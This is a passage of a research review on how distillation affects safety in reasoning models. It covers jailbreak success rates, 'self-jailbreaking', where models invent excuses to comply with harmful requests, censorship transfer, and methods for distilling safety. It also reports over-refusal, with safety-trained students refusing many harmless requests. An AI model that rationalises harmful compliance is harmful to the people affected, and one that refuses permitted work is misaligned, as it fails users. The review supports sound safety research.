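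Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning exercises. On average, the six students' accuracy at identifying risk rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, their refusals of risky requests rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and their rate of harmful replies fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Scores on math, science and coding tests changed by −4.1 to +5.0 points. The paper reports an 18.39-point gain in refusals when R1 is included, but the rates in its table differ by 8.39 points. The safety instructions shared categories with the benchmark, such as discrimination and infringement of rights, so the training may help less with other kinds of request.

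Safety training can also make a student refuse harmless requests, which Zhang and colleagues didn't measure. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two other safety-trained versions of the 7B student on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The original student refused 1.6% of them, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

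### How long reasoning weakens refusal

When an ordinary chat model refuses, it usually does so in its first few words. A reasoning model begins with something like "Okay, let me think about this" whatever the request, so the decision to refuse comes later. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 and its 70B student refused when their reasoning described a request as unsafe. The models answered when the reasoning didn't mention safety or described the request as acceptable.

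A model's reasoning can contain harmful detail even when its final answer is a refusal. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model asked how to break into an organization's network went through several methods, then noted that this was illegal and declined. On the code-tool test, 43.2% of the 70B student's final answers were safe, but only 35.0% of its reasoning was. On AIR-Bench, the figures were 46.0% and 40.4%.

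DeepSeek found a similar gap in R1. On HarmBench, R1 without its filter scored 58% for safety when judged on its final answers alone, and 35% when its reasoning was included. These scores exaggerate the danger because R1 did especially badly on requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. An online service can hide the reasoning from its users, but someone running an open-weight student can read all of it.

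The reasoning can also lead to a harmful answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes models that recognize a request as harmful and then invent a reason to comply. For example, a model asked how to steal customers' credit card details might assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defenses, although nothing in the request suggests this.

They tested a range of open-weight reasoning models, including R1's students, on 313 harmful requests. Attack success rates were below 5% for the models these were built on and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. Between 20% and 60% of the successful attacks involved at least one of these invented excuses, so the rest must have other causes.

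The clearest case is s1.1-7B, a safety-trained Qwen chat model that its developers trained further on only 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning about science problems and puzzles. Yong and Bach searched those examples for common excuses such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none, so the student didn't simply copy them. The effect is surprisingly large, given that Cao and colleagues found that training ordinary chat models on short math problems mostly left their refusals intact. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that training on long reasoning weakens safety in a way that its subject matter alone would not.

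Yong and Bach also tested whether the excuses cause compliance or merely accompany it. In 102 cases where s1.1-7B had written an excuse, they had the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. They measured the model's internal activity along two directions, one associated with complying and the other with judging a request harmful. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences changed both by 0.2 or less. When the researchers strengthened activity along the harmfulness direction just after an excuse, the model refused more often.

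The evidence that the models still understand harm is weaker. When asked directly, they labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe, but every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The models' reasoning is more convincing evidence, because in over 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model had correctly written that the request was harmful or illegal.

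The experiment also limited the models to 500 tokens of reasoning, whereas DeepSeek's training examples averaged over 5,000 tokens. Some of Zhou and colleagues' models identified the problem only at the end of their reasoning, and a short limit could cut such a model off before it reached that point. The rates of 60% to 95% may therefore be higher than they would be in normal use.

Two further results suggest that this weakness can be fixed. Yong and Bach cite an earlier study in which reasoning models became much safer when made to skip their reasoning. They also retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safety reasoning added to the original 1,000, and the new version refused over 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe replies still contained an excuse for complying in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway.

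Reasoning can also help a model refuse. The 70B student resisted more jailbreaks than the chat model it came from, and Zhou and colleagues saw cases in which a model identified the danger while reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, responded safely to 70.1% of AIR-Bench prompts and 80.9% of the cyberattack requests, far more than any open-weight model they tested. OpenAI doesn't disclose all of its safeguards, so external filters may account for part of that lead.

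### What newer evidence adds

The 2025 scores are now a poor guide to current products, but researchers still use R1's students, and some newer studies repeat the problem with starting checkpoints. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with chat models and reported that safety fell from 80% to 20% on one set of adversarial prompts. The chat model for the 1.5B student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepSeek had started from a raw model specialized in math, so that comparison mixes the effects of distillation with differences that existed before it.

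Kini and colleagues' other results were mixed. On average, the distilled models gave stereotyped replies to 10.5% of neutral prompts, compared with 4.9% for the chat models, and refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5%. But they leaked personal information about half as often as the chat models when the prompt encouraged them to leak it. A single safety score can hide that a model refuses too often in one area and too rarely in another.

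Tsatsos used the correct starting checkpoints for four of the students, with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. As Cao and colleagues did with chat models, he trained a probe to detect harmful requests on each raw model, then applied it unchanged to the student. The probe's accuracy, meaning the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by at most about one percentage point. The raw models evidently contained information about harm before any safety training, and the probes could still detect it after distillation. Some of that information is only about alarming language, because the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos didn't measure refusals, so a student could pass this test and still answer every harmful request.

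Later students can be considerably safer than those distilled from R1. *ThinkSafe* (2026) averages a model's rates of harmful replies on three tests with its rate of refusing harmless questions, so a lower score is better. R1's 8B student scored above 38, while Qwen3-8B, a newer model also distilled from larger ones, scored 19.6. Both students write out their reasoning, so neither distillation nor reasoning makes a high score inevitable. Open weights don't necessarily make a model less safe either. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety and security tests, the best open-weight models, including Phi-4 and versions of Gemma 4, matched or beat proprietary models on refusing harmful requests.

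There are still few before-and-after safety scores for distilled reasoning models released in 2026. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that would help by having developers report whether they tested safety after distillation and compared the result with the base model. Five of R1's six students were built on raw pretrained models, and none of these evaluations measured those models' refusals.

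## Do safeguards or censorship pass between companies' models?

DeepSeek distilled its students from a teacher it had built itself. When a company distills a competitor's model instead, people in public debate worry that copying an American model strips its safeguards, or that learning from a Chinese model imports its political censorship. The loss of safeguards is plausible, but the public evidence on the disputed models isn't enough to confirm it. Experiments suggest that a student easily picks up censorship from censored answers in its training data, but probably not from a censored teacher's answers on unrelated subjects.

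### The dispute over copied models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that American companies build in protections against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, and warned that models distilled this way "are unlikely to retain those safeguards". It explained how it had traced the accounts but reported no safety test of any model trained on the data.

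The US government joined the dispute in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies distilling American models. They say that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, and data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2.

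China rejected the July accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. Other experts said that the officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

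Anthropic had first released Fable 5 in June, so the window was somewhat longer than Xian counted. It was still far too short to build a frontier model from scratch, but it could have been long enough for a last round of fine-tuning on a nearly finished model. In that case, K3's response to a harmful request would depend heavily on the training Moonshot had already given it.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting skills in coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools, and the agencies list software engineering and math. Answers to such requests contain few refusals, so a student would learn little from them about when to refuse. The student also couldn't copy Fable 5's classifiers, because those are outside the model. Anthropic's word "retain" is therefore misleading, since K3 never had Claude's safeguards to lose. Moonshot's own training may have taught K3 to refuse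 some requests, and the Claude data may have weakened those refusals, as harmless data has done in other models.

The agencies also say that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3, which would make R1's students second-generation copies. The teachers they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1's first release in January 2025. Those two can't have been used to train the original R1, but they could have been used for later DeepSeek models.

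### What the Kimi K3 assessment can show

Government testers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly evaluated K3 within days of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or attack a simulated company network.

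K3 was less skilled at hacking than the best American models. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. On the simulated network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, that didn't make it as good at hacking as the best American models.

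The result on safeguards fits Anthropic's warning, but it also fits several other explanations. For example, Moonshot may have chosen not to train K3 to refuse hacking tasks, which any developer could do without using Claude. To attribute the result to distillation, researchers would need to know how K3 behaved before it was trained on any Claude data, and only Moonshot has the earlier checkpoints. They would also need to compare K3 with a similar model trained on equally good data from another source. GLM-5.2, the other Chinese model in the comparison, isn't suitable because the agencies accuse its developer, Z.AI, of distilling American models too.

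The institutes also did not compare K3's refusals with those of its alleged teacher. They switched off the external safeguards on the closed American models to measure those models' full capabilities. The test covered only cyberattacks, so it can't show how K3 handles requests about biological weapons, fraud or self-harm.

Controlled studies support Anthropic's warning better than K3 does. Student models trained on harmless answers often lose some of their refusals, and the medical student model in Jahan and Sun's experiment didn't acquire its teacher's refusals. But those models were small, and their developers did little or nothing afterwards to restore safety. A large company can add its own safety training after distillation, so the outcome for a commercial model depends on whether the company does so.

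### How much of R1's censorship reached its students

Researchers can study censorship more directly, because DeepSeek released both R1 and its students. Censorship is also easier to trace than ordinary refusals. Most chat models refuse to help build a bomb, so a student could have learned that refusal from almost any source. But if a student built on an American model starts to produce Chinese government positions on Taiwan, the most likely source is its Chinese teacher.

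In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) call censorship "local" when one model suppresses a topic that others discuss. They gathered questions about 96 sensitive topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any question that one of three American models treated as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. R1 answered 97.3% of these with a stock statement favorable to China and refused the rest. In both cases, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before answering.

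R1's censorship rate on these questions is 100% by construction, which exaggerates the contrast with any other model. But its rate was almost as high on a fresh set of 30 questions per topic. It censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics and more than 90% of the questions on another 20.

Each of the six students censored roughly 15 to 30 of the 10,030 questions (0.15% to 0.30%), while DeepSeek's V3, which the company had used in training R1, censored 13.4%. Most of the students' refusals concerned the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In one, the student identified itself as DeepSeek-R1, an assistant made by a Chinese company, and then gave R1's standard refusal. That response looks memorized, and Naseh and colleagues suspect that a few censored answers were accidentally included in the training data, which was largely math and code and seldom touched on Chinese politics.

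Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about the largest student, the 70B model that DeepSeek built on Llama 3.3. It refused requests about subjects such as Taiwan, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system, all of which plain Llama 3.3 discussed. Their method gets a model to list subjects it avoids and write six requests about each one, then counts a subject as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time.

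Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Rager and colleagues searched for subjects the student refuses, while Naseh and colleagues averaged results over thousands of questions, mostly written by ordinary people. This difference can't easily explain the whole disagreement, though, because Naseh's questions covered many of the same subjects and R1 had censored every question.

The two groups' results might also differ because of whether the student reasoned before answering. It had skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals that Rager and colleagues examined. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 itself answered 97.9% of the censored questions once they got it to reason first. A test setup that makes the student start reasoning could therefore hide most of its censorship. Neither group checked whether this explains the difference.

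A low refusal rate would be less reassuring if the student gave false answers instead. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wanted models that give false answers about subjects like Tiananmen, to test methods for getting the truth out of them. They tried R1's 70B student but dropped it because it told falsehoods significantly less often than R1 did, which they suggest was "possibly due to distillation into the uncensored Llama model". They mention this only in a footnote about early experiments and give no figures.

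These findings are compatible if the student picked up some of R1's censorship, but much less than R1 has. It would then look censored compared with Llama 3.3, its starting checkpoint, and fairly open compared with R1.

### Censored answers in the training data

Naseh and colleagues also tested how much censored data it takes for a student to learn censorship. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, and trained it on a published set of 1,000 reasoning examples. In other runs, they added a handful of questions about Taiwan with censored answers. They then asked each student 200 new questions about Taiwan.

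| Taiwan examples added | Type of answer | New questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | R1's stock statements, picked at random | 82.0% |
| 10 | R1's stock statements, picked for variety | 84.5% |
| 10 | One fixed refusal | 98.5% |
| 30 | R1's stock statements, picked at random | 95.5% |

Ten examples made up about 1% of the training data. The fixed refusal probably worked best because the student had just one sentence to learn. Yong and Bach likewise needed only 50 safety examples to restore a reasoning model's refusals. A student can apparently learn to refuse consistently on subjects such as credit card theft or Taiwan from very few examples.

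Ordinary skill tests would have shown little sign of the censorship. With 30 censored examples added to its training data, the student scored 81.2% on a set of math problems, compared with 84.6% without them, and its score on hard science questions rose slightly. But the censorship spread to Chinese political subjects that the examples didn't cover. The student also became more likely to skip its reasoning on biology, chemistry and physics questions, although its answers weren't necessarily wrong.

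The student in this experiment, Qwen, is a Chinese chat model whose own safety training may have made it unusually quick to learn censorship. This is an important weakness, and repeating the experiment with Llama as the student would show whether a model without that background learns censorship as easily.

The teacher doesn't have to be a censored model, because the student learns from the answers the developer collects, regardless of how the teacher would answer by default. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek wanted to use them to train its own models to steer away from such subjects, in which case an American model supplied material for Chinese censorship.

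### CTGT's finance experiment

A company that wants a cheap model for one job would rarely include political questions in its training data. CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, tested this case in July 2026 by using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The company's account is cgorlla's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The student worked through finance problems itself. Where it made a mistake, CTGT inserted a hint and trained it on the next 100 tokens of the corrected reasoning, using reverse KL.

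To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Pairing the questions helps distinguish Chinese political censorship, which would affect only the first answer, from the caution some models show about every atrocity, which would affect both. Four AI models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 scores from people.

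On the main political questions, the DeepSeek teacher had a 45-point gap within pairs, while every student's gap was within one point of its starting checkpoint's. In an example from the news site Semafor, the teacher was asked about detention camps for Uyghurs in China and claimed that there was no evidence of them, while the student said that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

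This result is clear but covers a narrow case. The training data contained nothing politically sensitive about China, so the student had no censored answers to copy, and any transfer would have had to happen through finance answers. Earlier studies found such hidden transfer mainly between models that share their starting weights. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS do not, so CTGT expected to find no transfer. In the discussion below cgorlla's post, several readers complained that the result was obvious. Others replied that it was still worth checking because many companies distill models for this sort of narrow task.

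The amount of training was also small. One critic quoted CTGT's write-up as listing 176 on-policy examples and 181 written completions. If each on-policy example covered 100 tokens, that part of the training corrected only about 17,600 tokens. It is also unclear how much finance the student learned from DeepSeek. The 83.6% headline finance score in cgorlla's post is for a different student, for which GPT-OSS-120B was its own teacher. A student that learned little from DeepSeek would have had little chance to pick up its censorship.

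CTGT builds custom models for companies in finance and other regulated industries, so it has a commercial interest in easing their fears about distillation. According to Semafor, it doesn't use Chinese models in the ones it sells. It has published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test. Its next planned experiment will use a Chinese teacher and a student from the Chinese Qwen family. This should be more informative, because the student may already share some of the teacher's habits and CTGT considers transfer most likely in that combination.

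GPT-OSS didn't have DeepSeek's censorship before training and didn't gain it, so CTGT's experiment didn't strip any censorship from the model. CTGT also didn't test whether the student kept its ordinary refusals. The experiment therefore doesn't support the Semafor reporter's conclusion that if censorship is so easy to strip away, other guardrails must be too.

### When censorship is in the starting checkpoint

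Using a Chinese model as a teacher is different from building on its weights. Semafor reports that the coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Such a model starts with whatever censorship its base has, and CTGT's result gives no reason to expect that censorship to disappear.

Even deliberate retraining can fail to remove censorship completely. The search company Perplexity retrained R1's 70B student to answer political questions and released the result. Rager and colleagues found that the full-precision model refused none of the sensitive subjects they had identified. When they stored its weights in 8 bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, it refused ten groups of those subjects. Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was running the 8-bit version in its public service. It fixed the problem in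 April 2025. A company that distills a model and then compresses it would need to test the compressed version.

Training on an American model's outputs doesn't necessarily make a Chinese model less censored, either. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the K2 family, which the US agencies say Moonshot trained partly on GPT-4o data. CAISI measured the share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, similar to a later version of R1, but 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic.

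If the agencies are right about GPT-4o, its answers didn't prevent this censorship, perhaps because they covered other subjects or were mostly in English. Moonshot may have trained the model to censor, or the model may have absorbed some of the censorship from Chinese text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) argues that training on text already censored by the state makes a model less likely to express the views that were removed. This can happen without any refusals in the data. A student trained on a Chinese teacher's general writing might pick up a similar slant, which CTGT's finance data could not have revealed.

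R1's students may censor more in Chinese than in English. Naseh and colleagues tested them only in English, where K2 Thinking also looked fairly open, and found censorship rates of 0.15% to 0.30%. When they translated their questions to test R1 itself, it censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but 61.2% in Farsi.

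## Can safety be distilled on purpose?

Safety can be distilled on purpose, at least in small models, but training a student to copy a safe teacher's answers sometimes makes it less safe. In most experiments so far, developers were distilling some other skill, and refusals changed as a side effect. When safe behavior is the goal, the best results come from letting the student write its own replies and correcting them token by token. Students distilled for safety usually also end up refusing some harmless requests.

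### Training on a safe teacher's answers

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to make three chat models harder to jailbreak in languages other than English. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and used LoRA to train the three student models on its replies. They tested every model on 3,150 different prompts. O1-mini looked like a good teacher because its attack success rate was 3.1%, lower than that of any student.

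The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column comes from a follow-up that used only the simplest refusals.

| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

These figures come from single runs. Over several random seeds, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, while Llama's small rise was indistinguishable from chance. Updating all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave 19.8%, so LoRA wasn't the cause. The rate also rose in larger students, by about 7 points in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and 8 points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama, though by less than 1 point in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

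Some of the rise in unsafe replies from Qwen3 8B may reflect better language ability. The training data contained no Swahili, and 87% of the original model's replies in Swahili were irrelevant or weren't proper sentences. Training reduced that share by about 10%, and unsafe replies rose correspondingly. The original model may therefore have seemed safer partly because it often couldn't write a coherent answer, which isn't a form of safety worth preserving.

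The researchers attribute much of the damage to borderline refusals, in which o1-mini stayed harmless but still discussed the subject, such as by explaining a controversial historical event or handling a risky role-play carefully. A scoring model classed 33% of the replies as borderline and 57% as simple refusals. A large model may be able to stop at the right point in such a discussion, but a small student could learn mainly to engage.

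Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they started, but Gemma still ended at more than twice its original rate. This follow-up also removed about 43% of the examples, and the researchers didn't try removing the same number at random, so some of the improvement may come from less training. Even with only simple refusals, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 70% to 61%.

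### Training on the reasoning behind a refusal

Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, tries to teach a student the reasons for a refusal, which a one-line refusal leaves out. A teacher receives a harmful or harmless prompt and a written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and then replies. A filter discards unsafe examples. The student trains on the reasoning and the reply without seeing the policy, so it has to learn to apply the rules from memory.

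Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried to distill safety from seven teachers, mostly R1's distilled students, into six chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This gave the chat models real protection in at least some cases. The success rate of an attack that keeps rewriting its prompt fell from 68% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

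Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but they didn't consistently produce safer students. This may be because the filter removes unsafe replies, so a safer teacher contributes more examples but not necessarily better ones. How well a particular student can follow a particular teacher's reasoning may also matter. Teacher size had a clearer effect on general ability. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost 48% to 57% of its score on math and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

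The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt and found many cases where a student gave an unsafe reply but replied safely more than half the time. The unsafe replies were closer than the safe ones to what the student's starting checkpoint would have produced, in both token probabilities and internal activity. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behavior survives from that checkpoint. The evidence is suggestive, but training had pushed the students towards long, policy-based refusals, so almost any other reply would look more like the starting checkpoint's.

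The measure is still useful for choosing between replies. Picking the one of eight replies that least resembled the starting checkpoint cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three tests, compared with taking a single reply. It also lowered scores by about 8% on math and 11% on general knowledge, and generating eight replies removes much of a small student's speed advantage.

### Correcting the student's own replies

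Deliberative alignment is off-policy in its distillation stage, so the student gets no correction when its own reasoning goes wrong. On-policy distillation supplies that correction, often by minimizing reverse KL over the student's whole reply, with p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's:

loss = Σ over positions of Σ p(a) · log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

Suppose a student has begun a burglary plan with "Sure, first" and the next token can only be "find" or "but". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is about 1.36, and "find" contributes its only positive term. Training therefore makes the student more likely to choose "but" and abandon the plan, even after starting it.

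In October 2026, Shang and colleagues used this approach to pass on safety that a teacher had learned unusually early, during pretraining. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, was trained on web data in which its developers had rephrased moderately unsafe pages and turned the worst ones into refusals or educational articles. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, is the same kind of model but had ordinary pretraining.

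Shang and colleagues weighted the distillation loss at 0.7 and ordinary training on instruction and safety examples at 0.3. They then trained every model on GSM8K, because harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals. The table shows average attack success on four tests before and after this extra training, along with average accuracy on general tasks.

| Model | Before | After | General ability |
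|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after chat training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |

SafeLM's off-policy and on-policy students looked equally safe before the math training, but afterward the off-policy student's attack success rate was three times as high. Ordinary safety training had already brought the rate down to 2.6%, so on-policy distillation helped mainly by making safety last. The last row shows that on-policy training wasn't enough without a teacher whose safety was durable.

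The on-policy student was trained with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL, so the difference in their results could come partly from the loss function. But Shang and colleagues offer evidence that the source of the training text mattered. At points where the original SmolLM2 had written harmful words, on-policy training lowered the probability of those words far more than off-policy training did.

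SafeLM was otherwise a weak model, scoring close to chance on a four-choice knowledge test. The student gained much of SafeLM's resistance without losing its own abilities, which suggests that a developer could do safety pretraining once, in a small model, and reuse the result in larger ones. The benefit shrank when Shang and colleagues tried this. After math training, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time against a distilled 3-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 18.7% against one given ordinary safety training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%.

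These students and their teacher split text into tokens differently, so the method first had to match up stretches of text. Pairing tokens by position alone left the 3-billion-parameter student less safe than ordinary safety training did, at 23.6%. In another experiment, SafeLM helped protect a model that also accepts images. Training on science questions raised that model's attack success rate from 0% to 8.8%, compared with 33.3% for a version with ordinary safety training.

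Deliberately harmful fine-tuning was much harder to resist. When a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, attacks in another test succeeded 51% of the time against the distilled SmolLM2 and 57% against the ordinary safety-trained one. When a fifth were harmful, the distilled student did no better than the ordinary one, while attacks on SafeLM still succeeded 23% of the time. Distillation taught the student to behave like SafeLM but did not make it as hard to retrain.

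### Using a safer version of the student as the teacher

A developer may not have a separate safe teacher whose probabilities it can read. But most chat models become safer when given a suitable instruction, so the developer can use a model with the instruction to teach a copy without it, a method called on-policy self-distillation.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called OPSA. The "safety tax" is the ability a model loses through safety training. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student. It is given a refusal instruction before harmful prompts and a helpful instruction before harmless ones. The student gets neither instruction, so training has to build the behavior into its weights. The loss weights forward and reverse KL equally.

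The instruction has to change the teacher's behavior substantially, or the student has little to learn. Fu and colleagues compared 30 candidate instructions by how often each one turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. They checked three of them, with success rates from 9% to 78%, and the instructions with higher rates produced safer students in all three models tested.

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, make the teacher safer without an instruction by adding activity along the refusal direction at every token. The steered teacher also refuses harmless requests, so the student learns from only part of its behavior. Li and colleagues choose the 50 tokens whose probabilities rise most consistently under this steering, such as "Sorry" and "illegal", and apply the reverse KL formula only to those tokens. They use 100 harmful prompts and no general training data.

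The table shows each model's scores before and after training with OPSA or SafeSteer. The rates of harmful replies are percentages averaged over three tests for OPSA and seven for SafeSteer. The general ability scores also come from different tests, so the changes within each row are more informative than the differences between methods.

| Method and student | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused, after | General ability |
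|---|---|---|---|
| OPSA, Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 → 15.4 | 6.4 | 51.7 → 48.0 |
| OPSA, Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2 → 3.9 | 11.9 | 71.4 → 72.0 |
| OPSA, Qwen3 8B | 27.3 → 1.9 | 6.2 | 84.0 → 86.6 |
| OPSA, R1's 1.5B student | 73.3 → 32.3 | 6.3 | 61.2 → 60.9 |
| OPSA, R1's 8B student | 54.8 → 8.8 | 4.1 | 73.0 → 71.8 |
| SafeSteer, Qwen3 4B | 2.9 → 0.9 | – | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| SafeSteer, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6 → 1.5 | – | 68.9 → 69.2 |
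| SafeSteer, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 → 4.1 | – | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| SafeSteer, Llama 3 8B | 3.8 → 3.5 | – | 63.6 → 63.2 |

OPSA made much larger improvements than SafeSteer because its reasoning models started out much less safe. SafeSteer began with chat models that already refused most of the requests, and its gains on the two Llama models were small. OPSA also shows that later distillation can repair safety even in R1's students.

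Both methods largely preserved general ability, except in the smallest OPSA student. But all five OPSA students became more likely to refuse harmless requests, which each had refused less than 2% of the time before training. SafeSteer's main tests don't directly measure refusals of harmless requests. Its students' scores for following ordinary instructions fell by about one or two points, so they clearly hadn't copied the teacher's habit of refusing everything. A modest increase in needless refusals could still be hard to see in those scores.

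Fu and colleagues also compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, an off-policy alternative in which a model trains on safe replies it wrote earlier when instructed to refuse. Averaged over the five models, OPSA's rate of harmful replies was 4.7 points lower, its rate of refusing harmless requests was 2.9 points lower, and its general ability score was 3.0 points higher. OPSA uses both the teacher's full probabilities and the student's current replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Both methods did better than training on safe answers from R1's 70B student. Training on those answers raised Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful replies from 27% to 34%, which is another case of a student becoming less safe by copying safe text.

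OPSA worked best against attacks that force a reply to begin with compliant words, which never succeeded against its two larger Qwen students. This fits the finding that the teacher and student differ most over the first ten or so tokens. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies were harder to stop. They succeeded 12.8% of the time against OPSA's Qwen3 8B and 8.6% of the time against ThinkSafe's.

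The student can also get poor guidance from later tokens. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had the teacher continue partly written unsafe replies. The teacher became much less likely to finish them safely as the unsafe part grew longer. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total difference between teacher and student. Roughly half of the difference at those tokens was unrelated to safety, because the added instruction also changes the teacher's style.

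Liu and colleagues' method starts with short replies and allows longer ones only when the teacher can still correct them. It corrects about 2% of the tokens, those connected with refusing or considering harm. They report better safety and reasoning than with correction at every token, with about half the compute for generating replies.

However, choosing the tokens badly can make a model much less safe. When Li and colleagues selected them from text generated by an unsteered Llama 3 8B, they got mostly line breaks and other formatting. Training on those tokens raised the attack success rate on one test from 1% to 75%.

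### Students that refuse too much

A student can get an almost perfect safety score by refusing nearly everything. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on refusals it had written itself, so that it would refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Its average rate of unsafe replies on three general tests fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate on 250 safe prompts that merely sound dangerous rose from 2% to 74%.

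Adding harmless questions with helpful answers to the training data reduces needless refusals, especially when the answers are in the student's own words. In a separate comparison, refusals of safe prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when Qwen's own answers replaced another model's. Training on pairs of similar prompts, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, also helped. On new pairs, needless refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell less, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

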